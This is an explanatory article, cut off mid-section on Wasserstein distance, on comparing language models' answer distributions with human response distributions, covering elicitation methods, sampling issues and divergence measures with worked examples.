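# Comparing the answer distributions of language models and people: methods and what they can show

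## Why compare distributions of answers and not only accuracy?

Language models, which are programs that write text, are usually tested on questions with known answers. The share a model gets right is its accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether the model answers as people do. To test that, researchers put the same questions to the model and to a group of people, record how often each possible answer is given, and compare the two sets of proportions. The approach comes from the psychology of reasoning and has since grown considerably. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with human participants on 258 experiments from cognitive science.

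### Items, options and why a model's answers vary

An item is one question or problem given in the same form to people and a model. For a multiple-choice item, the response distribution is the share of answers each option receives. If 100 people answer and 30 choose option B, B's share is 30 per cent. The human distribution usually comes from different people who each answered once. For models, researchers often use repeated sampling, in which a single model answers the same item many times in separate sessions, with no memory of the earlier ones.

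A language model can give different answers to the same question because its text is generated by random draws, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Suppose a model is about to name its choice on a four-option item, and its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D are 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. At temperature T the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

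qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the four figures stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 68, 25, 6 and 1 per cent, and as T approaches zero the model answers A every time. If A is correct, accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent, though the model itself has not changed. Chance affects the answer even more in models that write out a chain of reasoning first, since each token of the chain is also sampled.

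Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the options:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, measured here in bits, is zero when everyone gives the same answer. When answers are split evenly among four options, it is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. When the shares are 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, it is about 1.65 bits.

### Two models with the same score

In this invented example, two models, X and Y, answer an item with four options, of which A is correct. The figures are percentages of answers.

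| | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Model X | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Model Y | 50 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Both models and people answer this item correctly half the time. Entropy is also the same in all three rows, at 1.65 bits, because it ignores which option has which share. When people answer wrongly, they choose B 60% of the time, and so does X. Y, however, chooses B in only 10% of its wrong answers and mostly chooses D, which few people choose. A quarter of all Y's answers would have to move from D to B to match people's.

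Accuracy over a whole test also doesn't show which items a system fails on. In image recognition, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that two systems with equal accuracy can fail on different pictures, and can also give different wrong labels to the same picture. Error consistency measures the first difference. It takes the share of pictures on which two systems are both right or both wrong and corrects it for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Two systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 82 per cent agreement is not evidence of a common strategy.

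*Beyond accuracy* (2020) argues that when two systems are nearly always right, their few errors are the most informative trials. Its measure, error consistency, is still used in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026). But error consistency can't show whether two systems chose the same wrong answer, because it records only whether each answer was right or wrong. Showing this requires comparing the wrong options they chose.

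### What the comparison is for

Researchers compare answer distributions as well as accuracy for three reasons. Some items have no right answer. On items that do have one, the wrong answers are evidence about the reasoning behind them. And some people want to use a model in place of a human population.

Many everyday inferences have no right answer, so a model can't be scored for accuracy on them. One example is judging how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual, given that there was an accident on the highway. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked 25 to 30 people to rate the likelihood of each of 210 such inferences from 0 to 100. Many of the experiments that Wu and colleagues gathered also lack a right answer, such as those in which participants judge who is to blame when several people helped to bring about a bad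 outcome. In these cases, the model can be compared with the distribution of human answers, and a sensible standard is that it should come about as close to that distribution as a second group of people would.

When a question has a right answer, comparing distributions can show whether models and people make the same mistakes. A good wrong option attracts people who have a particular misunderstanding. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) examined models' wrong answers to 3,202 four-option questions from school subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. When models of very different sizes answered incorrectly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer roughly 49 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three wrong options.

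Models' wrong answers do resemble students', but only partly. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.37 between the probabilities that models gave to the wrong options and the shares of students who chose them. At least for the choice of wrong answer, the resemblance hardly depended on how good the model was. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose the students' most common wrong answer 52 per cent of the time.

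The measure of success for this purpose leaves out the correct option, as Liu and colleagues did, so that a model's correct answers do not hide the pattern in its errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of work on language models, Mondorf and Plank (2024) make a related distinction between reasoning performance, which is about outcomes, and reasoning behaviour, which includes the steps that lead to them. A response distribution does not fit neatly into either category, because it gives more information than a score but still consists of final answers. Whether similar answers imply similar reasoning is a separate dispute.

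The third use is the most practical. Wu and colleagues mention researchers who want to try out an experiment on simulated participants before they pay real ones, and companies that want to test products on simulated users. Both need a model that matches a particular population, including its minority answers, on questions for which no human data exist yet. A more accurate model can match that population less well.

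A third model, Z, that always answered A on the item above would be the most accurate of the three. It would be useless for studying mistakes because it makes none, so the researcher would have to find harder items. It would also fail as a stand-in for students. A teacher who tried out the test on Z would conclude that no students choose option B, when 30 per cent of the class do. If the item were a survey question with no correct option, Z would give only the most popular answer and leave out the views of the other half of the respondents.

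A close match is not always desirable. A program that got half the items wrong in the way students do would be a poor tutor, although one that could predict those mistakes would be valuable. This problem is more acute in work on values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) measures whether a prompt that names a country, or is in another language, moves a model's answers towards the matching human responses in the World Values Survey. It records the size of the shift separately, because a model's answers can move a long way in the wrong direction. It takes no position on whether moving closer is good.

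### Where the approach comes from

Psychologists of reasoning were comparing predicted answers with the full range of human answers well before language models could be asked the same questions. They most often used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All bakers are artists" and "No chemists are bakers". There are 64 possible pairs of premises, and a person asked what follows has nine possible responses: eight forms of conclusion and "nothing follows". *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) pooled six studies that covered all 64 pairs, with about 156 participants in total, and reported the percentage of people who gave each response.

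The bakers and chemists are an example of the hardest valid pair in the collection. Only 1 per cent of participants drew the correct conclusion, that some artists are not chemists (the bakers, at least). Nearly four in five concluded that no chemists are artists, or that no artists are chemists. Entropy for this pair was 1.84 bits, lower than for many pairs that people solved more often. Harder syllogisms generally drew more varied answers, with a correlation of −0.52 between accuracy and entropy, but this one is hard because people agree on the wrong conclusion. An accuracy of 1 per cent could also have come from people guessing at random among several wrong conclusions.

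Khemlani and Johnson-Laird used these data to test how well seven theories of reasoning predicted people's errors as well as their correct conclusions. For each pair of premises, they counted a response as real if at least 16 per cent of participants gave it, compared with the 11 per cent expected if people chose at random among the nine possible responses. They then scored each theory on whether it predicted the real responses and ruled out the others. The theory that people reason with mental models, small imagined situations that fit the premises, predicted 95 per cent of the real responses but ruled out only 74 per cent of the others. A theory that traced errors to illicit conversion (reading "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A") predicted 44 per cent and ruled out 93 per cent. No theory gave an adequate account. The scoring also ignored how common each real response was, so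 one that 20 per cent of people gave counted the same as one that 80 per cent gave.

In computing, the idea of comparing answer distributions arose from a debate about labels. Programs for textual inference decide whether one sentence follows from another. To train and test them, researchers had a few people label each pair of sentences, took the majority or average judgment as the truth, and treated disagreement as noise. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether it was noise. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 pairs on a sliding scale and set aside ten ratings per pair. They then fitted two distributions to the remaining ratings for each pair. One had a single peak, as expected if disagreement were noise around one true answer, and the other could have several.

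A single peak was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but about 20 per cent had a substantial second cluster of opinion. People split, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Descriptions with several peaks generally predicted the held-back ratings better, which is evidence that the clusters were not accidents of the sample. In a smaller test, ratings varied more when people had more context, a whole paragraph rather than a sentence, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski allow that this could partly reflect tired readers. They concluded that a program should have to predict the full distribution of human judgments.

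Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of some 4,600 items. For one item, labellers judged whether a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labellers had said yes, so yes was the official answer. Of the 100 new labels, 93 said that the description left the matter open. For another item, about whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety", the new labels split exactly in half.

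Nie and colleagues also ran nine language models of the day on these items and found no apparent link between a model's accuracy and its closeness to the human distribution. On one of their three sets, assigning equal probability to the three labels came closer to the human distribution than any of the nine models did. They had picked the items in that set because earlier labellers disagreed about them, which favours an even split, and nobody had trained the models to reproduce disagreement. Still, the most accurate model on that set was further from the human distribution than some of the less accurate ones.

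Researchers brought the approach to large language models through opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) converted 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into multiple-choice items. They took the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer letter, rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, and compared them with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. One model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, much like the imaginary Z.

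Santurkar and colleagues described their method as a way to probe model behaviour and warned against treating it as a benchmark to maximise, because a model that matches a group's answers may also match its prejudices. The models they tested are long out of date, but *Speak vs. Know* (2026) still uses their scoring method.

*CogGym* compares people with models released between April 2024 and April 2026, using psychologists' materials that include many items with no right answer. Wu and colleagues correlated average human responses (or, on multiple-choice items, the share choosing each option) with the models' and squared the result, so that 1 would be a perfect fit. The best model reached 0.59 on text experiments. Comparing two halves of the human participants in the same way gave 0.93. Larger and newer models fit better, but their fit improved far more slowly than their scores on tests of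 mathematics, science and programming, which were already close to full marks.

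## Where do the human and the model distributions come from?

How closely a model seems to match people depends on which people answered and on the elicitation method, meaning how researchers obtain a response distribution from the model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) put the same survey questions to GPT-4 using several elicitation methods. With one method, GPT-4's answers were further from people's than a guess that gives every option an equal share, while with another they were much closer than that guess.

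### The human sample

A human distribution describes the people who answered, and who they are varies a lot between studies. The Pew surveys use a panel meant to represent American adults. *Reliability of Distribution Predictions by LLMs* (Suzuki, Katayama and colleagues, 2025) uses Yahoo! News polls in Japan, which are open to anyone who chooses to vote. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses data from economics games on an online platform and from a personality test with about a million responses from 158 countries. People who choose to take a personality test online aren't a random sample of any country, so a model could match their answers without matching those of the wider public, or the reverse.

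The number of people per item limits the precision of the shares. If n people answer and a share p of them choose an option, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an option that 30 per cent choose, this is about 8 percentage points with 30 people, 5 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) avoids much of this noise on the human side by always estimating the human shares from the full survey datasets, although its models answer for only about 100 sampled respondents per question.

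Kamath and colleagues checked their data by having 30 new participants rate 30 of the items. The new average ratings put the items in almost the same order as the old ones (a rank correlation of 0.98), which is reassuring. The two sets of distributions also did not differ significantly in a statistical test, but this is weaker evidence. With 30 people in each set, the test can detect a difference in a single item only if the share of ratings below some point on the scale differs by at least about 35 percentage points.

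Some paid participants click through a study without reading it. Researchers screen for them with attention checks, such as a question with an instruction to choose option C. Suppose that one in ten of the participants who pass these checks still picks at random among four options. True shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent then become 47.5, 29.5, 16 and 7. The share of the rarest answer grows by two-fifths, which matters if researchers treat wrong answers as evidence of a misunderstanding. But strict screening may also remove hurried or weak readers who would have made genuine mistakes.

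Participants can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, and this error flatters the model. If a fraction c of them do so, and the chatbot answers as the tested model does, the recorded share of each option is

recorded share = (1 − c) × human share + c × model share

If a fraction c of the people surveyed have the model answer for them, the measured difference on every option shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size. If one in five does this, a true difference of 25 percentage points is measured as 20. A simple attention check, such as an instruction to choose option C, does little to catch them, because a chatbot can follow it.

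Data from before chatbots came into wide use, such as the syllogism studies that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled in 2012, don't have this problem, but a model may have seen the results in training. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, simulated voters in the 2016 American and 2017 German elections. They added the 2025 German election because its survey results were unlikely to be in the tested models' training data.

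### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling works on any model that a researcher can send questions to, including one that reasons at length before it answers. The researcher has to keep the wording and settings fixed, and needs a rule for handling refusals and unreadable replies, since dropping them changes the shares of the other answers. The resulting distribution describes the answers users would get from the model at those settings.

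Measuring how often a model gives rare answers takes many samples. In 20 samples, an option that the model picks 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of never appearing. A worse problem is that many models give the same answer nearly every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. In 200 separate calls it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answer, but it still didn't produce the requested mix of answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that 300 requests to Llama-3.3-70B for a single travel destination produced only two places.

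### Token probabilities

Instead of drawing samples, researchers can read the probabilities that the draw would use, as Santurkar and colleagues did with the Pew questions. They end the prompt where the answer should come and rescale the next-token probabilities of the option labels:

qᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

where the sum runs over the permitted labels only. A single call gives the whole distribution with no sampling noise. The method needs either a copy of the model or a service that returns probabilities. Some services return only the likeliest tokens (20 in OpenAI's case, Ahnert and colleagues note), so an unpopular option may be missing.

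This measures how the model would answer if its next token had to be one of the labels, even though the model may be very unlikely to write a label next. Suppose A has a probability of 0.2 per cent and B 0.1 per cent, and nearly all the rest is on the word "The", which would begin a sentence. After rescaling, A gets 67 per cent and B gets 33 per cent, although together they had only 0.3 per cent of the original probability.

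*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one still produced a normal-looking forecast, but across the test such forecasts were no better than chance at identifying the questions a reader would answer correctly.

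The fix was to begin the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" so that a number would naturally come next. The forecasts then did slightly better than chance. Guo and colleagues also propose adding up the probabilities of the permitted options before rescaling and treating a total below one half as a warning. This check needs no human data.

Reasoning models raise a further difficulty. If a model writes a chain of reasoning r before its final answer a to an item x, the distribution of its final answers is

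P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

When a model reasons before answering, its answer distribution is an average over all the chains of thought it might write, weighted by each chain's probability. Token probabilities taken before the chain instead describe the answer the model would give without reasoning. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026), which studies models that also take images, calls the two "different conditional events".

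Whether a model answers at once or reasons first can reverse a conclusion about its human likeness. Suppose most people choose B, a tempting wrong answer, on some item. A model that has to answer at once might put 70 per cent on B and look very human. If the same model can reason first, it might choose the correct answer, A, in 95 chains out of 100, while few people choose A.

Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities of reasoning models after the chain of reasoning, which solves only part of the problem. The chain has usually reached an answer by then, so nearly all the probability goes to one label, and the probabilities describe only that chain. To estimate the average across chains, the researcher still has to sample many of them.

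Researchers must also choose whether to let a model reason before it answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that written reasoning made models' survey answers less varied, apparently because it committed them to a single justification. The paper recommends asking for direct answers when the aim is to reproduce human variety. This advice suits opinion surveys better than reasoning problems, where people also stop to think.

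### Verbalised distributions

The third option is to ask the model for the percentages directly. This takes one call and a reply that a program can read. It measures the model's prediction about a group rather than its own choice. A model that always answers A may still correctly predict that 30 per cent of students will answer B.

Meister and colleagues compared methods on the same items, using five models that are now old. The items came from American and international opinion surveys and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to match the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women. The methods included token probabilities, verbalised percentages and having the model write 30 answers in a row in one reply. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, which is half the sum of the absolute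 differences between the two sets of shares. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Verbalised percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363, better than the token probabilities of all three models. The sequence method is at a disadvantage because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. When the prompt gave the bias of a coin, the token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were still far off, while the stated percentages were close. This suggests that the gap between methods doesn't come only from a lack of information about people.

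Verbalised percentages were also slightly better than human guesses. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4 scored 0.204 and people who tried to predict the shares scored 0.250, where lower is better. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

Ahnert and colleagues found a similar result in a much larger comparison, generating 32 million simulated survey responses with eight methods and ten open models. Verbalised percentages consistently matched the answers of population groups well, and methods based on token probabilities often did worse.

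Even when the percentages a model states closely match people's answers, a researcher can't infer from them how the model itself would answer. *Speak vs. Know* tested this on the World Values Survey with three open models. It asked each model to state the percentage of people in a country who would give each answer, and separately to answer as a typical respondent from that country, taking the second distribution from token probabilities. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37 per cent of questions. When the prompts named no country, so that the model was in effect answering for itself, it differed on 32 to 44 per cent.

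Neither method was clearly better at finding the answer most people gave. The verbalised percentages matched the shape of the human distribution better, because the token probabilities put too much weight on one or two options. But the verbalised percentages were a little too even. Mongolia was one model's second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents had spread their answers almost evenly, so nearly even percentages fitted them well.

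*Speak vs. Know* proposes mixing the two distributions, weighted so that the mixture usually keeps the top answer from the token probabilities. Across six models and three other sets of questions, agreement on that answer rose from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, while the distance from the human distributions grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is a practical compromise but hard to interpret, because it is neither the model's prediction about people nor the distribution of its own answers. The focus on the top answer also suits a model that always gives its most likely answer, whereas at higher temperatures the other answers matter too.

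### Do stated percentages rest on knowledge?

A model might produce plausible percentages by following cues in the prompt, without knowing much about people. Suzuki and colleagues tested this with ten open models and 714 three-option polls. They gave each model hints about the real result, such as the ranking of the options or a rough size for each ("very high", "low"), and all ten models reconstructed the percentages better with hints than without.

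They then altered the results, swapping the shares of the two most popular options in one version and those of the highest and lowest in a more absurd one. In a poll on the World Series, for example, 81 per cent of voters had backed the Dodgers, 14 per cent the Yankees, and 5 per cent were not sure. The reversed version had 81 per cent not sure and 5 per cent for the Dodgers. The original and reversed results contain the same three numbers, so a model that only turned ranks into typical percentages would reconstruct both equally well. Knowledge about voters should make a model less likely to follow the false hint, and so lower its score on the reversed results.

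Many models scored worse, and the drop was larger for the reversed polls than for the swapped ones. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models resisted the hints more than the smaller ones, which tended to follow them. OLMo 2 resisted more after training on human preferences. So the larger models' percentages do draw on something learned earlier, though that knowledge may not be very precise. A model could use common sense to reject the idea that four voters in five have no view on the World Series, without knowing whether the Dodgers had 81 per cent or 60. The same resistance would also work against a researcher who gave the model a true but surprising result.

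### Variation across people and within a model

Human answers vary across people, while model answers vary across repeated samples from a single model. This difference would remain even with a perfect sample of people and a perfect measurement of the model's distribution. If people split evenly between A and B, half might always choose A and half always B, or everyone might waver. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. A model that gives each answer half the time is more like a single person who wavers.

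Where the distributions come from matters most when comparing answers across several items. Suppose the same half of a class gets two items wrong because of a misconception. A model that errs at random on half its attempts matches the class perfectly when the items are compared one at a time, since both get each item wrong half the time. But half the class gets both items wrong, while the model, answering each item in a separate session, gets both wrong in only a quarter of pairs.

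Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, tried to imitate the variation in people's answers to questions such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd, which people answer on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They suggest that people disagree partly because they picture different things (paid actors, say, or painted dummies), while a model answers from a single set of expectations. So they had Llama 3 70B write 12 short stories about each of 798 phrases and answer the question in the setting of each story.

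Overall, the stories made the match worse. They scored 0.24 on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, while plain token probabilities scored 0.17. An even spread scored 0.34, so token probabilities did better than a blind guess here, although they did worse than one on opinion questions. The stories did improve the match for some phrases, such as "homemade cat", where they introduced knitted and cardboard cats and the divergence fell from 1.00 to 0.33.

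Persona prompts are the more common way to make the model's distribution reflect differences between people. The researcher writes a short description of each simulated respondent, asks the model to answer as that person, and pools the answers. This requires data on how traits such as age, income and party go together in the population. The method measures how the model's answers change with the description, but the description covers only some of the ways people differ. The American election data that Ahnert and colleagues used include an extremely conservative, strongly Republican Texan who voted for Hillary Clinton. The pooled answers will include votes like this only if the model sometimes gives an answer other than the most likely one for a description.

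Giving a model personas seldom makes its answers match the human distribution. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question 50 times for each of a set of personas, and for 57 per cent of persona-question pairs it never changed its answer. Copying the profiles of actual survey respondents didn't improve the match to the human data. Personas can also bring in stereotypes. Meister and colleagues found that, when asked how likely they were to read a given book, models answering as Democrats chose "very likely" 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions reduced the error considerably.

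A model can predict individuals well and still match the group's answer distribution poorly. If 70 per cent of people with a certain profile choose A, the best guess for each of them is A, and the pooled guesses put A at 100 per cent. Huang and colleagues scored 20 models on both tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals but ninth at matching distributions, while Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on psychology experiments, came eighteenth on the first task and second on the other.

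Researchers can also pool several models and treat each as one participant. This requires access to the models and a rule for weighting them, and the resulting spread measures differences between developers' products. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and the most frequent answers from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Pooling the six would give varied answers, although each model mostly repeats its own. Adding or dropping one model would change the result, and there is no natural population of models for the pool to represent. Models trained on much of the same text may also share mistakes, so ten of them can provide less information than ten independent respondents.

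### Option order and wording

Part of a measured gap between the human and model distributions may come from how the question is laid out. Models can favour an option for its label or position, regardless of its content. Pham, Qu and colleagues warn in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that small changes in the wording or format of the options can shift token-based estimates.

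Ahnert and colleagues asked each question in four versions, with the options in the original or reversed order and with letters or full text. They scored agreement between the versions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with verbalised percentages and 0.74 when the model had to pick one option in a fixed format. Models with seven or eight billion parameters reached only 0.49 even with the fixed format.

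People's answers can be more stable than this. Kamath and colleagues gave another 30 participants a slightly reworded version of their task, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. But people's answers sometimes depend on the order of the options too, so a fair comparison needs to record which order people saw.

Researchers usually correct for the effect of option order by showing the model the options in several orders, converting the letters back into the answers they stood for, and averaging the results. Suppose a model favours two answers equally but adds 20 percentage points to whichever comes first. It gives 70% and 30% in one order and 30% and 70% in the other, which average to the correct 50% each. But a model that always picks the first option also averages 50% each, so it would look like an evenly divided public. Reporting the results for each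 order as well as the average shows when this has happened.

Jang and colleagues varied the option order, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt, and the pooled answers moved closer to the human ones. This might have happened only because the answers were spread more evenly. To check, they compared the new answers of two open models with the percentages that each model stated when asked directly. Qwen3-8B's answers were closer to its stated percentages (a distance of 0.291) than to an even spread (0.360), so the added variety was at least partly in the right direction. Changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference.

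## How is the gap between two distributions measured?

Researchers can use many formulas to measure the gap between a model's response distribution and people's, and the choice of formula can determine which of two models comes out closer to people. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten of these measures. One consideration it lists for choosing among them is whether the measure has a meaning that fits the problem.

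One invented item is enough to compare the main measures. People answer it as they did in the earlier example. A new model, V, chooses A more often than people do and never chooses D. The figures are percentages of answers.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Model V | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are option i. Both are fractions, so 50 per cent is 0.50.

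### Total variation distance

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For model V the differences are 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60. Half of that, 0.30, is the smallest share of V's answers that would have to change to match people's. 20 per cent of its answers would move from A to B, 5 per cent from A to C and 5 per cent from A to D.

Total variation also equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions, as *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) sets out. The overlap is the sum, across all options, of the smaller of the two shares. Here it is 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.70, which gives a total variation of 0.30. Total variation also limits how well anyone could tell the two sources apart from a single answer. If a coin toss decides whether an observer sees an answer from a person or from V, the best strategy is to guess "model" after an A and "person" after anything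 else. That strategy is right 65 per cent of the time, which is half of 1 + 0.30.

Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the factor of one half, which would turn V's 0.30 into 0.60. A more basic limitation is that total variation counts an error of five percentage points the same on every answer. V's error on C (10 per cent instead of 15) adds as much as its error on D (0 instead of 5), even though V has dropped D entirely.

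### Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Kullback-Leibler divergence is based on the ratio between an option's share of people's answers and its share of the model's answers. Each person who picks an option contributes one bit if it is twice as common among people as in the model's answers, and two bits if it is four times as common. People who pick options that the model overuses contribute negative amounts, but the divergence, which is the average over all people, is never below zero.

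From people to model V, the divergence is infinite. One person in 20 chooses D, V never does, and dividing by zero leaves no finite ratio. In the other direction the sum runs over V's answers, so D drops out:

D(q‖p) = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.33 bits

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to the measure because reversing the order of people and model could change the conclusion about whether the model represents people. But the two directions answer different questions. A researcher who worries that the model misses minority answers has a reason to measure from people to model, though the result is then infinite if the model never gives even one of the answers people give.

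It may also be missing only by chance, because the researcher drew too few samples. The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every option. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared which of several correct solutions people and models choose on puzzles. Where they needed logarithms of the shares, they added half a count to each option:

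smoothed share = (count + ½) / (n + k/2)

where n is the number of answers and k the number of options. If V's shares come from 100 samples, this makes the divergence from people to V 0.38 bits. If exactly the same shares come from 1,000 samples, it is 0.56 bits, because half a count is now a smaller share. A researcher who instead added one ten-billionth to each share would get 1.67 bits. The finite number therefore depends heavily on a constant that the researcher picked, and a paper that gives the divergence without the constant has not given enough to interpret it. Wang and colleagues used unsmoothed proportions for every measure that could handle zeros.

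### Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

The average of the distributions for people and V is 65, 20, 12.5 and 2.5 per cent. The divergence from people to this average is 0.076 bits and from V to the average is 0.107 bits, and the mean of the two is about 0.092 bits. The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it is always finite because every option that either distribution uses has a share above zero in the average.

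JSD can also be explained with the coin-toss game. Before seeing an answer, the observer needs one bit of information to know whether it came from a person or the model. JSD is the fraction of that bit that one answer provides on average. It reaches 1 only when people and the model never give the same answer.

The square root of the divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance, about 0.30 for V. (It nearly equals the total variation distance here by coincidence.) Unlike the divergence, the Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Halving a small gap on every option halves the Jensen-Shannon distance but cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so a model with half the divergence of another does not have half the gap.

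Papers and software are inconsistent about which measure they call the Jensen-Shannon divergence and which they call the distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the abbreviation JSD for the distance, and notes in a footnote that the divergence is more usual. The standard function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the distance. The function in R Documentation's *jsd* entry returns the divergence. A user complained on GitHub that another R package returns the divergence under the name "distance".

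The base of the logarithm causes further confusion. Both the SciPy function and the R function use natural logarithms unless the user asks for another base, and the maximum divergence is then 0.693 instead of 1. The same comparison between people and V can therefore appear as any of four numbers:

| | Base 2 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| Distance | 0.303 | 0.252 |

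A "JSD" of 0.252 in one paper and a "JSD" of 0.092 in another could describe the same gap between a model and people, but a reader comparing the two numbers would think the first model was nearly three times as far from people.

### Chi-square divergence

χ²(q‖p) = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

Chi-square divergence squares each difference and divides the square by the human share, which gives errors on rare options more weight. V is off by five percentage points on both C and D, but the error adds 0.05 to the total on option D and only 0.017 on option C. The total is 0.38, and the measure has no upper limit. Gibbs and Su note that authors differ on which distribution goes in the denominator. Dividing by V's shares instead would make the result infinite. The related chi-square test uses counts, so its result also depends on how many answers the researcher collected.

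Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, show how much the weight a measure gives to rare options can matter. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners who handle security alarms. The models' distributions were close to the human ones by JSD, but chi-square divergence ranked the models very differently and showed large mismatches for most of them. The researchers attribute this to the models reproducing the overall shape of the human answers but giving rare options too much probability.

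However, their two scores, 1 − JSD and 1/(1 + χ²), are not on comparable scales, although a perfect match scores 1 on both. Model V would score 0.91 on the first and 0.72 on the second for the same answers. The chi-square scores are therefore lower partly because of the formula, and the change in ranking is better evidence that the measures disagree. The ranking is also uncertain, because with only 20 respondents, each person accounts for five percentage points, and the small human shares that the chi-square formula divides by are poorly estimated.

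### Wasserstein distance

None of the measures so far takes account of the order of the options. Wasserstein distance does. It treats each distribution as piles of earth along a line and asks for the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. With options one step apart,

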